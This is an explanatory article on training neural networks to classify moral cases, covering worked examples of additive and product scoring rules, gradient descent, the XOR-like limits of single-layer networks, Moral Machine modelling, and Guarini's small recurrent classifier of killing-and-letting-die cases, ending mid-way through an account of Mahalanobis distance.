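# Learning ethical judgements from labelled cases with neural networks

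## What does it mean to learn ethical judgements from labelled cases?

Learning ethical judgements from labelled cases combines machine learning and moral philosophy. A researcher collects descriptions of actions, labels each with a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong", and trains a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) until its outputs match the verdicts. The researcher then tests the network on actions it was not trained on. Some people want to build machines that behave decently around humans, while others want a working model of how humans judge. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained a small network on cases of killing and letting die, distinguishes these motives in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011). He says his own aim is to understand people, though he sees no reason why one project couldn't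 serve both.

A toy example introduces most of the vocabulary. Ann trips on the stairs and knocks Ben over, and Ben breaks his wrist. Carl pushes Dan down the same stairs on purpose, and Dan breaks his wrist too. Eve waves to a neighbour. Almost everyone would say only Carl did something wrong.

Each of these descriptions of an action in its circumstances is a *case*. A simple network can't read English, so somebody has to turn the cases into numbers, usually by picking a few properties and scoring them. A property supplied to the network in this way is a *feature*. The verdict attached to a case is its *label*. With two features, harm and voluntariness, and with "permissible" meaning no more than "not wrong", the data look like this:

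| Case | Harm | Voluntary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann trips and injures Ben | 1 | 0 | permissible |
| Carl pushes and injures Dan | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| Eve waves to a neighbour | 0 | 1 | permissible |

A *classifier* is a function that takes a case and returns a verdict, or the probability of one. Before training, its weights are arbitrary, and so are its verdicts. Training compares each verdict with the case's label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

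Getting the three training cases right proves very little, since a program that stored the table would do as well. So researchers keep some labelled cases, called *held-out cases*, out of training and use them as a test. Here the only combination of features missing from the table is the harmless accident, in which Fay drops a pencil. Nobody thinks Fay did wrong, but the three training labels don't imply this. They fit the rule "wrong if harmful and voluntary", but they also fit the silly rule "wrong if the two features have the same value", which would make Fay's act wrong. Unlike the training cases, Fay's case can show which of the two rules a classifier has learned.

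### Rules and examples

The reason to learn ethical judgements from cases, rather than program them as rules, is that it isn't obvious how many exceptions a rule needs. The rule "harming people on purpose is wrong" needs an exception for surgeons, who cut people open on purpose, and another for self-defence.

People have tried writing ethical rules by hand. Researchers call this the top-down approach and learning from examples the bottom-up approach (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Computational Machine Ethics*). Jeremy, a program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), is a clear example of the top-down approach. It applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest net pleasure. For each person an act affects, the user estimates the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8,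 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the act with the highest total. Suppose an act has an even chance of delighting one person (2 × 0.5 = 1) and will very likely annoy another a bit (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8). Its total is 0.2, so the program recommends it over doing nothing, which scores 0.

The arithmetic is consistent and always produces an answer, but most ethicists reject some of those answers. With certain numbers, the calculation could justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and colleagues therefore moved to the theory of W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises, making amends and avoiding harm. Any of these can be overridden by a stronger duty in a particular case. This sounds much more like ordinary morality, but a program needs an instruction for what to do when duties conflict,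 and Ross offers only intuition.

They used cases to fill this gap. Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option on three duties (preventing harm, improving the patient's life, respecting the patient's autonomy) and labels one option as right. In one training case, a patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The ethicist labels accepting the refusal as right, because the decision is fully the patient's own. The program learned a principle from four of the 18 possible cases, and that principle covered the rest.

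MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming rather than a neural network. This technique searches for a logical rule consistent with every example, so the result is still a rule, but unlike Jeremy's, no human wrote it. Still, there are only 18 possible cases, and the people who chose the three duties and fixed the scales had already settled much of the ethics before the learning started.

Researchers turned to examples partly because principles conflict, and partly because exceptions to a rule are hard to list. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) gives one such exception in its title. The rule about reading could be amended with "unless driving", then with "unless you are the lifeguard on duty", and so on, but a person who sees a driver reading can judge the case without a list. The researchers therefore collected judgements instead of listing exceptions. For each pairing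 of an action and a situation, they asked five people whether the action was morally appropriate, inappropriate or physically impossible.

A third reason is that people often judge cases with confidence but can't say what rule they are using. The philosopher Paul Churchland develops this point furthest in *Rules* (2015). A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best shot, but the instruction is nearly useless to someone who can't yet see who that is. Churchland's relative, Aunt Betty, lost all capacity for language after a stroke. She could no longer understand a rule, let alone state one, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly.

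These anecdotes and analogies support less than Churchland concludes from them. Most English speakers can't state the rules of English grammar either, and linguists don't conclude that there are none. The examples do support a weaker claim, which is enough for someone who wants to train a classifier: asking people for their rules is a poor way to find out how they judge, and asking them for verdicts on cases might be a better one.

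### From prototypes to crowds

Churchland also proposed that moral knowledge is a learned space of prototypes, an idea he had been developing since the 1990s. He explains the mechanism with a simplified network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, which carry the picture, and five output cells, one for each emotion. Between them is a *hidden layer* of 80 cells. Every input cell connects to every hidden cell, making 327,680 connections, and each connection strengthens or weakens the signal it carries.

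Each face produces a pattern of activity across the 80 hidden cells. This pattern is a list of 80 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 80 dimensions. Before training, the points fall anywhere. Training adjusts the connections until happy faces are close together, angry faces are grouped somewhere else, and the output cells respond differently to each region. The result is a *similarity space*, in which the network treats two faces as alike if their points are close, however different the photographs look. The points in a region cluster around a typical instance, called its prototype.

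Churchland suggests that people handle actions in the same way. Lying and cheating sit near each other, kindness sits far from both, and people judge a new act by finding the closest prototype. He imagines a schoolchild who sees Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. The child thinks "theft" within a second and tells Johnny off. But perhaps Michael had stolen the banana that morning, and Johnny was taking it back. On the prototype view, the child put the case in the wrong region because they were missing one fact, not because they applied a false rule.

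This picture is attractive but mostly conjecture. Churchland himself calls the face network a cartoon, and the moral version of the space was his guess about what a brain might contain. *Toward a cognitive neurobiology of the moral virtues* (2010), a reprint of one of his earlier essays, opens with the remark that the decade since had fulfilled his hopes "beyond even my own fond expectations", and it mentions brain imaging. But finding where in the brain moral judgement happens does not show that it works by matching cases to the nearest prototype. Churchland is careful not to derive any moral rule from facts about how brains work.

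Machine ethics, the field MedEthEx belongs to, formed in the 2000s around the practical side of the question. The field's early datasets were small because experts labelled them by hand. Datasets became much larger when researchers began to collect labels from the public over the internet. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Zhong and colleagues summarise, gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars, such as whether to spare the passengers or the pedestrians. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes.

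Around the same time, networks became able to take in ordinary prose, so people could enter an anecdote as text and no longer had to score harm from 0 to 1. Delphi, the language model presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), combined a large network with judgements from a large crowd.

### What a label may stand for

The label "wrong" next to Carl's case could mean that most people call the act wrong, that ethicists call it wrong, or that it is wrong. Toy examples like Carl's hide this ambiguity because the label would be the same under all three meanings. The choice of meaning could matter a lot for the patient who refuses the antibiotic. The label in that case records the intuitions of two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist, but a survey of the patient's neighbours might well give the opposite answer, and either group could be mistaken.

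In the survey sense, a network trained on labelled cases learns to predict what people like those who supplied the labels would say about a new case. Lourie and colleagues pair each anecdote with the whole spread of judgements it received, and they stress that many situations divide people. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that one can't reasonably expect such a network to do more than mimic the population that supplied the data. That seems right, and accurate prediction doesn't remove the limit. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) asks what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an act right and 30% think it wrong, and predicting those percentages exactly would not answer the question.

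Expert labels have a longer history. Zhong and colleagues describe a system from 1999 that judged new cases in engineering ethics by comparing them with about 400 cases that a professional board of engineers had analysed and published. Experts know the field and can give reasons, but they are scarce and they disagree. Anderson and colleagues admit that their method can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree on the answers, and they chose medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than most.

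The remaining meaning, that the act really is wrong, is the one people usually care about, and no survey or panel can establish it directly. Philosophers call claims about what people judge to be right *descriptive* and claims about what is right *normative*. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 of them never defined their terms. Several claimed to describe people's judgements but then used their models to give verdicts on new situations.

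Talat and colleagues think this slide is unavoidable, because producing any moral judgement is prescriptive. That general claim looks too strong. A pollster can predict the winner of an election without voting for anyone, and a program could likewise report that most people would disapprove of an act without prescribing anything. But if the program prints only "it's wrong", its users have no way of knowing that it is predicting what most people would say.

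A label often starts as the researcher's own opinion. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) is unusually open about this. The researchers wrote pairs of options, with one intended as better, and treated their own choices as hypotheses for five annotators to check. They kept a moral pair only if at least four annotators picked the intended option and the pair passed some further tests. This produces clean labels, but it also removes the pairs on which people split, where a second opinion would be most useful.

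Whichever meaning a researcher has in mind, the method assumes that the labels are correct in the sense the eventual user needs. If whoever labelled the stair cases believed that clumsiness is a sin, the network would learn to condemn Ann. The method also assumes that the features are complete, so that the network receives everything that bears on the verdict. Suppose Carl pushed Dan to get him out of the way of a falling beam. Most people would change the label, but both numbers in Carl's row would stay the same.

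## How does a network turn harm and voluntariness into a verdict?

Suppose for now that the labels on the stair cases are right and that only harm and voluntariness matter. The simplest way for a classifier to turn these two numbers into a verdict is to multiply each by a weight, add the results and a constant, and output "wrong" if the total is above zero.

Write v for voluntariness and h for harm, each either 0 or 1. Only an act that is both voluntary and harmful has the label "wrong". This score gets every case right:

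z = 10v + 10h − 15

The weights are made up, like the cases, and many other numbers would work too. Voluntariness and harm each have a weight of 10, so they count equally towards "wrong". The constant, −15, is the *bias*. It is low enough that one 10 can't bring the score above zero, but two can.

A score can be any number, so the classifier turns it into a probability with the *sigmoid function*:

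probability of "wrong" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive score gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative score gives one close to 0. The score is also the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 5 means odds of e^5, or about 148 to 1. The formula is not specific to morality. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use it in *Speech and Language Processing* to decide whether a film review is positive, and they expect "awesome" to get a positive weight and "abysmal" a negative one.

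Fay, who dropped a pencil, was a held-out case before. If she joins the training data, the four possible combinations come out like this:

| Case | v | h | Score z | Probability of "wrong" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay drops a pencil | 0 | 0 | −15 | 0.0000003 | permissible |
| Ann trips and injures Ben | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 | permissible |
| Eve waves to a neighbour | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 | permissible |
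| Carl pushes and injures Dan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | wrong |

If we plot v on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, the four cases are the corners of a square. The score is zero along the straight line v + h = 1.5, which cuts off the top right corner, where Carl's case is. This line is the *decision boundary*, where the verdict changes. Cases on Carl's side of it are "wrong" and the rest are "permissible". If someone scores a push as half-voluntary (v = 0.5) and it breaks a wrist (h = 1), the case lands exactly on the line and the probability is 0.5.

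Without the bias, no weights would fit the labels. Ann's label requires the harm weight to be zero or less, Eve's requires the same of the voluntariness weight, and Carl's requires the two weights to add up to more than zero. The philosopher Geoff Keeling gives this proof in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021), where he asks whether reasons for and against an act add up like weights on a pair of scales. He dislikes saving this view by adding a bias, because a bias works like an extra reason, and nobody notices themselves weighing it. In the stair cases, though, the bias can naturally be read as a presumption that an act is permissible until enough counts against it. The classifier can use the bias without any account of where that presumption comes from, though a philosopher may want one.

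### Finding the weights

Nobody has to pick the weights by hand. Training needs a measure of error, called a *loss*, and a procedure for reducing it. The usual loss for this kind of classifier is the cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 if the label is "wrong" and 0 if it is "permissible", and let p be the classifier's probability of "wrong". For a single case,

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Since y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For Carl that probability is 0.993, so the loss is about 0.007. If somebody had labelled Carl's push "permissible", the loss would be about 5. The more confident the classifier is in a wrong label, the larger the loss, with no upper limit.

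The procedure is *gradient descent*. It works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin show that the slope for a weight is the error, p − y, times the value of that weight's feature. For the bias, it is just the error. The size of the step depends on the learning rate, which here is 0.1.

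Both weights and the bias start at zero, so Carl's score is 0 and p is 0.5. His y is 1, which makes the error −0.5. Both of his features are 1, so the slope is −0.5 for each weight and for the bias. One gradient step subtracts a tenth of each slope, which raises all three numbers from 0 to 0.05. Carl's new score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. His probability of "wrong" rises from 0.5 to 0.537, and his loss falls from 0.693 to 0.621.

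The same step also raised Ann's probability to 0.525, although she only tripped. Suppose her case comes next. The error is 0.525. Her voluntariness is 0, so the slope for the voluntariness weight is 0 and that weight stays at 0.05. The harm weight and the bias both fall to about −0.003. Because a step only changes the weights of features that are present in the case, the classifier gradually separates the contribution of one feature from that of another.

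At this point harm counts very slightly in an act's favour, which is wrong, but further rounds of training correct it. Three of the four labels are "permissible", so at first training mainly lowers the bias. Once the bias is low, Carl's error is larger than Ann's or Eve's, and both weights increase.

The weights keep growing past 10 if training continues. If the weights and the bias all double, to 20, 20 and −30, the decision boundary doesn't move, but Carl's probability rises from 0.993 to 0.99995 and the total loss falls. As long as a straight line can separate the labels, scaling up the weights and bias this way always lowers the loss, so they grow until training ends. The "99.3% wrong" figure therefore depends partly on how long the network was trained, which is a good reason not to read it as a degree of moral certainty.

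### Two rules that fit the same cases

Adding isn't the only way to combine two features. Here is a different score, which multiplies them:

z = 10vh − 5

The product vh is 1 for Carl and 0 for everyone else, so Carl's score is 5 and the other three scores are −5. This rule gives the correct verdict on all four cases, as the additive rule did.

The two rules also agree on almost all in-between cases. The additive boundary is a straight line from the point v = 0.5, h = 1 to the point v = 1, h = 0.5. The product boundary is a curve that joins the same two points and bows slightly towards the corner v = h = 0. The region between them covers less than 3% of the square. An act with v = h = 0.72 falls in this region. It is permissible under the additive rule, because the features add up to 1.44, which is below 1.5, and wrong under the product rule, because their product is 0.518, which is above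 0.5. A researcher who tested the classifier on random cases from inside the square could easily miss the difference.

But suppose Gus, who has never been ill, has a seizure while driving a bus, and the crash injures dozens of people. His act is wholly involuntary, so v = 0. Let the harm be 3, on a scale where a broken wrist is 1. The product rule gives a score of −5, the same as Ann's. The additive rule gives 30 − 15 = 15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999997 that Gus did wrong. The odds are over three million to one, compared with 148 to one for Carl, who pushed a man down the stairs on purpose.

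Choosing better weights doesn't solve the problem. Carl and Eve differ only in harm, and only Carl did wrong, so any additive score that fits the labels must have a positive weight for harm. The score then keeps rising as harm increases, even when voluntariness is 0, and eventually passes zero. Every additive classifier that gets the four cases right will therefore classify a sufficiently harmful pure accident as wrong.

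Adding Gus's case to the training data with the label "permissible" corrects the verdict on him, but the same error returns at a higher level of harm. A voluntariness weight of 10, a harm weight of 3 and a bias of −11.5 fit all five cases, yet they give an involuntary harm of 4 a score of 0.5, which again means "wrong". A researcher could instead cap harm at 1, so that Gus's case looks just like Ann's. This gives the right verdict, but the network can then no longer distinguish a broken wrist from a disaster.

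The training loss can't show which rule better matches people's judgement of Gus, because the comparison depends on the size of the weights. With the numbers above, the average loss over the four training cases is 0.0050 for the additive rule and 0.0067 for the product rule. But doubling the product rule to 20vh − 10 makes its loss the smaller of the two without changing any verdict.

Most people would prefer the product rule here, because it makes harm count only to the extent that the act was voluntary. Philosophers have long disputed the assumption that moral factors add up, and *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) argues against it. But the product rule isn't a correct account of morality either. Suppose Carl deliberately shoves Dan and leaves a bruise, with v = 1 and h = 0.3. Both rules give the shove a score of −2, which makes it permissible. The four labelled examples didn't include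 a case like this one or the bus case.

### When no straight line will do

So far the additive classifier has at least fit its training data, but it can't fit some sets of moral cases.

Ivy has promised to water her neighbour's plants, and Jack has promised a friend that he will beat up an innocent man. Let K be 1 if the promise is kept and 0 if it isn't, and let P be 1 if the promise is to harm an innocent person and 0 if it is ordinary. These cases are also constructed, and nobody in them has a hidden excuse.

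| Case | K | P | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy waters the plants | 1 | 0 | permissible |
| Ivy leaves the plants to die | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| Jack beats up the man | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| Jack leaves the man alone | 0 | 1 | permissible |

The act is wrong exactly when K and P are equal. Try to find a weight a for K, a weight c for P and a bias b such that the score aK + cP + b is positive for the wrong acts and zero or less for the others. The four labels require the following:

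- Ivy leaves the plants to die: b > 0
- Jack beats up the man: a + c + b > 0
- Ivy waters the plants: a + b ≤ 0
- Jack leaves the man alone: c + b ≤ 0

Adding the two requirements for the wrong acts gives a + c + 2b > 0, and adding the two for the permissible acts gives a + c + 2b ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so no such weights exist.

The same proof can be drawn as a picture. The wrong acts are at two opposite corners of the square, and the permissible acts are at the other two. If a straight line separated the wrong acts from the permissible ones, the centre of the square would be on the same side as the wrong acts, since it lies halfway between them. But the centre also lies halfway between the permissible acts, so it would have to be on their side too, which is impossible.

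The failure shows up in gradient descent. If the weights and the bias start at zero, every case has a probability of 0.5. Over all four cases together, the two errors of −0.5 and the two errors of 0.5 cancel for each weight and for the bias, so every slope is zero and training leaves every probability at 0.5. A different starting point wouldn't lead to a better result. Jurafsky and Martin note that the loss for this kind of classifier has no false minima to get stuck in, so a point where every slope is zero is the best the classifier can do.

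In computer science this is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem with the answers reversed. The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* prove the XOR version with four inequalities like the ones above. According to the companion chapter *Breaking Through*, Minsky and Papert proved the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, and a practical method of training networks with more layers came 17 years later.

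More layers do solve the problem. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. (The name is short for "rectified linear unit", and many networks use this function in their hidden layers.) Now consider this score, where a positive value again means "wrong":

score = 0.5 − relu(K − P) − relu(P − K)

Each relu is one hidden unit. The first is 1 only when Ivy waters the plants, and the second is 1 only when Jack leaves the man alone. If either unit is 1, the score drops from 0.5 to −0.5. When Ivy lets the plants die or Jack beats up the man, both units are 0 and the score stays at 0.5, so all four verdicts are correct.

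The hidden layer moves the cases. *Breaking Through* describes this as a change of coordinates that the network learns from data, after which a straight line is enough to separate the cases. Ivy's broken promise and Jack's kept one move from opposite corners of the original square to the same point, where both hidden units are 0. A line can then separate that point from the two permissible acts.

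It is tempting to say that this network has found out what the two wrong acts have in common. That would suit Churchland's picture, in which learning to judge means learning which acts are alike. But here is another network:

score = relu(1 − K − P) + relu(K + P − 1) − 0.5

This network gives every case exactly the same score as the previous one, but its hidden layer reverses the arrangement. The two permissible acts share a point, and the two wrong acts are far apart. So the verdicts alone don't determine the similarity space, that is, which acts the network represents as similar.

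Training a hidden layer uses the same kind of step as before, with each error traced back through the output weights to the hidden units. But gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best weights, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it can get stuck when a network has several layers. The starting weights also have to be small random numbers, not zeros. If two hidden units started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would always receive the same corrections and act as a single unit.

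### What a hidden layer can't do for Gus

A network with a hidden layer can come close to the product rule inside the square, but this does not guarantee that it will judge Gus fairly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the range of the training data, the output of a two-layer relu network trained by gradient descent quickly approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Gus lies in the direction where harm increases and voluntariness stays at zero. If the line slopes upwards there, the network will judge a sufficiently harmful accident to be wrong, but if it is flat or slopes downwards, no accident will count as wrong. The only relevant labels, Fay's at harm 0 and Ann's at harm 1, both require a negative score, which is compatible with any of these slopes.

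The network's probability also won't necessarily be near 0.5, which would serve as a warning. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Hein and colleagues that relu networks can make arbitrarily confident predictions far from their data. Gus's three million to one is a small example of this. The same paper reports measurements of a network that uses GELU, a smoother alternative to relu. That network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

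*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that these networks extrapolate well when the true rule is linear. If morality were additive, then, a network might judge extreme cases very well, and Gus really would have done wrong. Anyone who thinks he didn't has reason to collect labels for serious accidents before using a network to judge them.

### Describing the cases differently

The promise cases can also be solved without a hidden layer, by describing the same four acts with two new features instead of K and P. B is 1 if the act breaks a binding promise, and N is 1 if it harms an innocent person. This assumes that a promise to beat up an innocent man was never binding.

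| Case | B | N | 10B + 10N − 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy waters the plants | 0 | 0 | −5 | permissible |
| Ivy leaves the plants to die | 1 | 0 | 5 | wrong |
| Jack beats up the man | 0 | 1 | 5 | wrong |
| Jack leaves the man alone | 0 | 0 | −5 | permissible |

A simple additive score now gets every case in the table right. It also gives a sensible answer for a combination that isn't in the table. A babysitter who promised to watch a child, but wanders off and lets the child get hurt, would score 15.

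Under the old description, keeping a promise seemed to make Ivy's act permissible and Jack's act wrong. Holists about reasons, who think that what counts for one act can count against another, could cite this as an example. Under the new description, breaking a binding promise always counts towards "wrong", and so does harming an innocent person. The acts and labels are the same under both descriptions, so the reversal depended on how somebody chose to describe the cases.

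On these four cases, the new features B and N have the same values as the two hidden units of the second network above, relu(1 − K − P) and relu(K + P − 1) respectively. A person who redescribes the cases by hand can therefore arrive at the same columns of numbers as a network that learns a hidden layer.

However, "binding" is a moral word. Whoever fills in column B has to decide that Jack's promise doesn't bind him, which was most of what made the case interesting. The classifier's task is easier because a person has already done part of it. Jurafsky and Martin give a harmless example of the same technique, in which a programmer combines simpler features into a new one to help a program tell whether a full stop ends a sentence or belongs to an abbreviation such as "St." Combining features by hand takes a lot of effort, which is one reason researchers now let networks learn the combinations.

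Philosophers who think that reasons add up defend themselves in a similar way. In one of Keeling's examples, two villains are trying to reach two switches, and a bomb will destroy all life on Earth if exactly one villain gets past the guards. If both get through, the switches match and nothing happens. So we ought to panic if one villain gets through but not if both do, and no weights for the two villains can produce that answer. The defender replies that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain got past the guards, and that using this as the feature solves the problem. Keeling grants that the reply isn't obviously ad hoc.

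That reply seems fair for the bomb, but it is dangerous if people can use it without restriction, because any set of labels becomes additive if one of the features is "is wrong". The claim that moral features add up therefore has little content until someone specifies which features are allowed, preferably before looking at the labels. Redescription also can't restore a fact that nobody recorded, such as the falling beam in Carl's case.

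In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used a network to find which redescriptions were worth making. They took about 12 million decisions from the Moral Machine, in which an empty self-driving car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their additive model gave each kind of character a value, with penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. When the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, the model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. A network with hidden layers, trained on the same basic facts with the cross-entropy loss, predicted 80%.

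The researchers examined the dilemmas where the network predicted better than the additive model and looked for patterns it might be using. One was that people treat a choice between a human and an animal as a special case, in which jaywalking hardly matters. The researchers added this as a feature of the additive model, along with five similar ones, such as whether the choice is between old and young people. The additive model then predicted people's choices almost as well as the network did. It still made mistakes when all the humans were criminals, because people were less keen to save them from the car, so the researchers planned to add a feature for that too.

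## What did a small network learn from cases of killing and letting die?

Marcello Guarini's Moral Case Classifier learned from 59 cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or lets the other die, whereas the network that helped to explain the Moral Machine data learned from about 12 million decisions. The classifier is useful because it is small enough for a person to look at what its hidden layer does with every case and check whether anything like Churchland's similarity space is there. Guarini didn't build it to settle moral questions, and nobody would use it for that.

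Guarini built several versions. The first, from 2006, learned from 22 cases, and he tested it on 38 more. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, calls the network "relatively good" at classifying them, but adds that it could learn a bias about men or women. If Jack did something permissible in the training data and Jill never did the same thing, the network could judge Jill differently for doing it. Nothing in the data marks a name as morally irrelevant, so the modeller has to show the network both versions of each case.

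Guarini describes a later version, with 59 training cases and 267 held-out cases, in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013).

### Reading a case one phrase at a time

Every case has the same form: a person, an action, another person, and then possibly some motives and some consequences. There are two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences, which makes 18 phrases in total. Each phrase has its own code, a list of eight numbers. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, a companion paper on the same network, gives these examples:

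| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 |

Here 1 means permissible and −1 means impermissible. This reverses the sign used for the stair cases, where a positive score meant "wrong".

The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It also has 24 *context units*, which store a copy of the hidden layer's previous state. A network with this kind of memory is a *simple recurrent network*. When the code for "Jill" arrives, the hidden units respond to it, and the context units copy their response. When "kills" arrives, the hidden units respond to both its code and the stored copy. The context units copy each new response, so by the last phrase the 24 hidden values can reflect the whole case. Without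 the context units, the output would depend only on the last phrase, so every case ending in "the lives of many innocents are saved" would get the same verdict.

Guarini could not get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. With 24, it has 192 connections from the inputs to the hidden layer and 24 to the output, not counting those from the context units. With so many adjustable weights and only 59 training cases, it might memorise the labels, so the 267 held-out cases are an important test of whether it learned more than that.

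### Verdicts on unfinished cases

Guarini tried two ways of training. In *straight training*, the target output stays at zero until the case is complete. In *subcase training*, the network also gets a verdict on the unfinished case as it goes along. For the self-defence case, the targets might look like this (the partial verdicts are an illustration):

| Latest phrase | Straight target | Subcase target |
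|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | 0 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| to defend the innocent | 0 | 1 |
| the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 | 1 |

Subcase training worked far better than straight training. Some networks learned the cases only with subcase training, and when both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

The likely reason is that straight training gives little feedback about individual phrases. Five of the six targets in the table are zero, so most corrections only train the network to output zero. The one informative correction comes at the end, when only a trace of "in self-defence" remains in the context units. The usual method for training simple recurrent networks doesn't propagate errors back to earlier steps, so nothing directly trains the network to preserve that trace. Subcase training corrects the network right after the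 phrase appears. It also produces pairs of cases that differ by a single phrase, which makes it easier to learn what the phrase adds.

One drawback of this is that somebody has to decide the verdict on each unfinished case, so more of the modeller's own ethics goes into the data. Training the network on a verdict after each motive and consequence also strongly favours treating each phrase as counting separately towards one verdict or the other. Guarini later argues that the network does this, which is less surprising given how he trained it.

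Because the network reads one phrase at a time, the order of the phrases could also affect its verdict. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared two networks that classify moral situations. Only one was subject to order effects, and it had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise. An undesirable sensitivity to order may therefore come from a useful mechanism.

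### The violinist and the imposed burden

Guarini chose some of the cases to mimic a famous argument about abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Thomson asked readers to imagine being kidnapped and waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think it is permissible to disconnect yourself. Thomson suggests that pregnancy after rape is similar, because someone has used force to make one life depend on another. She argues that if disconnecting yourself is permissible, so is abortion after rape, even if the fetus is a person.

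Some people accept the verdict on the violinist but reject the one on abortion. They say that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini gave the network this combination of views. He labelled cases as permissible when someone escapes an imposed burden by letting another person die, and as impermissible when someone escapes it by killing. He takes no side on abortion. He wanted to know how a person could classify two cases differently and still find them similar, as people do when Thomson's argument changes their minds.

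The network made no mistakes on the held-out cases of this kind. In 33 of them, someone killed and got free of a burden, and the network classified all of these as impermissible. In another 33, someone allowed a death and got free of a burden, and it classified all of these as permissible. The training data contained only four cases of each kind.

A program that checked only for the word "kills" would also get all 66 of these cases right. It would fail on others, such as killing in self-defence or letting someone die out of revenge. Neither of the 2013 papers gives an overall score for the 267 held-out cases, so they don't show how often the network got the harder ones right.

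### Inside the hidden layer

After the network has processed a whole case, each of its 24 hidden units holds a number, so the case is a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used *principal component analysis* to see how the 326 points are arranged.

If two hidden units nearly always have the same value, plotting one against the other puts the cases close to a diagonal line. We can then work out both values almost exactly from a case's position along the diagonal. The diagonal is the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most. The second component is the direction at right angles to it. With 24 units, principal component analysis finds 24 such directions, each at right angles to all the others, and ranks them by how much the cases vary along them. The calculation doesn't use the labels.

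Guarini drew the first 14 components in a single picture by representing each case as a cone. The centre of the base shows three components, the width of the base and the height of the cone show one each, the direction of the tip shows three, and the colours of the base and the shell show three each.

The first component separated the verdicts, with permissible cases to the left of zero and impermissible ones to the right. Within each side, cases tended to lie further to the right if they involved more features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents, and further to the left if they involved self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden or the relief of extreme suffering.

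Other components showed finer patterns. Permissible cases scored high on the fifth component if they included freedom from a burden or the saving of many innocent lives, and higher still if they included both.

The training labels showed only which cases were permissible, not which were similar, so Guarini says we get the similarity space "for free". He compares this to how children learn to see similarities between acts, although adults rarely explain those similarities in detail.

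That description is fair, but the separation along the first component is less remarkable than it looks. The output unit can only separate cases with a flat boundary, so a network that has learned its labels must put the permissible and impermissible cases on opposite sides of it. The finer patterns are more interesting because the labels didn't obviously require them. But networks that give identical verdicts can have quite different hidden layers, as the two solutions to the promise cases showed, and neither paper reports whether these patterns reappear when training starts from different weights.

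### Impermissible, but closer to the permissible cases

The strangest result concerns the following case, which Guarini calls C:

Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden. As a result, she is free from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy.

He means this to represent the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy that resulted from rape, with "Jack" as the fetus. The network classified C as impermissible, as it had been trained to. Yet in the hidden layer, C was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

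"Closer" here refers to *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the average of a group while allowing for how spread out the group is. If x is the point, μ the group's average and S its covariance matrix (a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together), then

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

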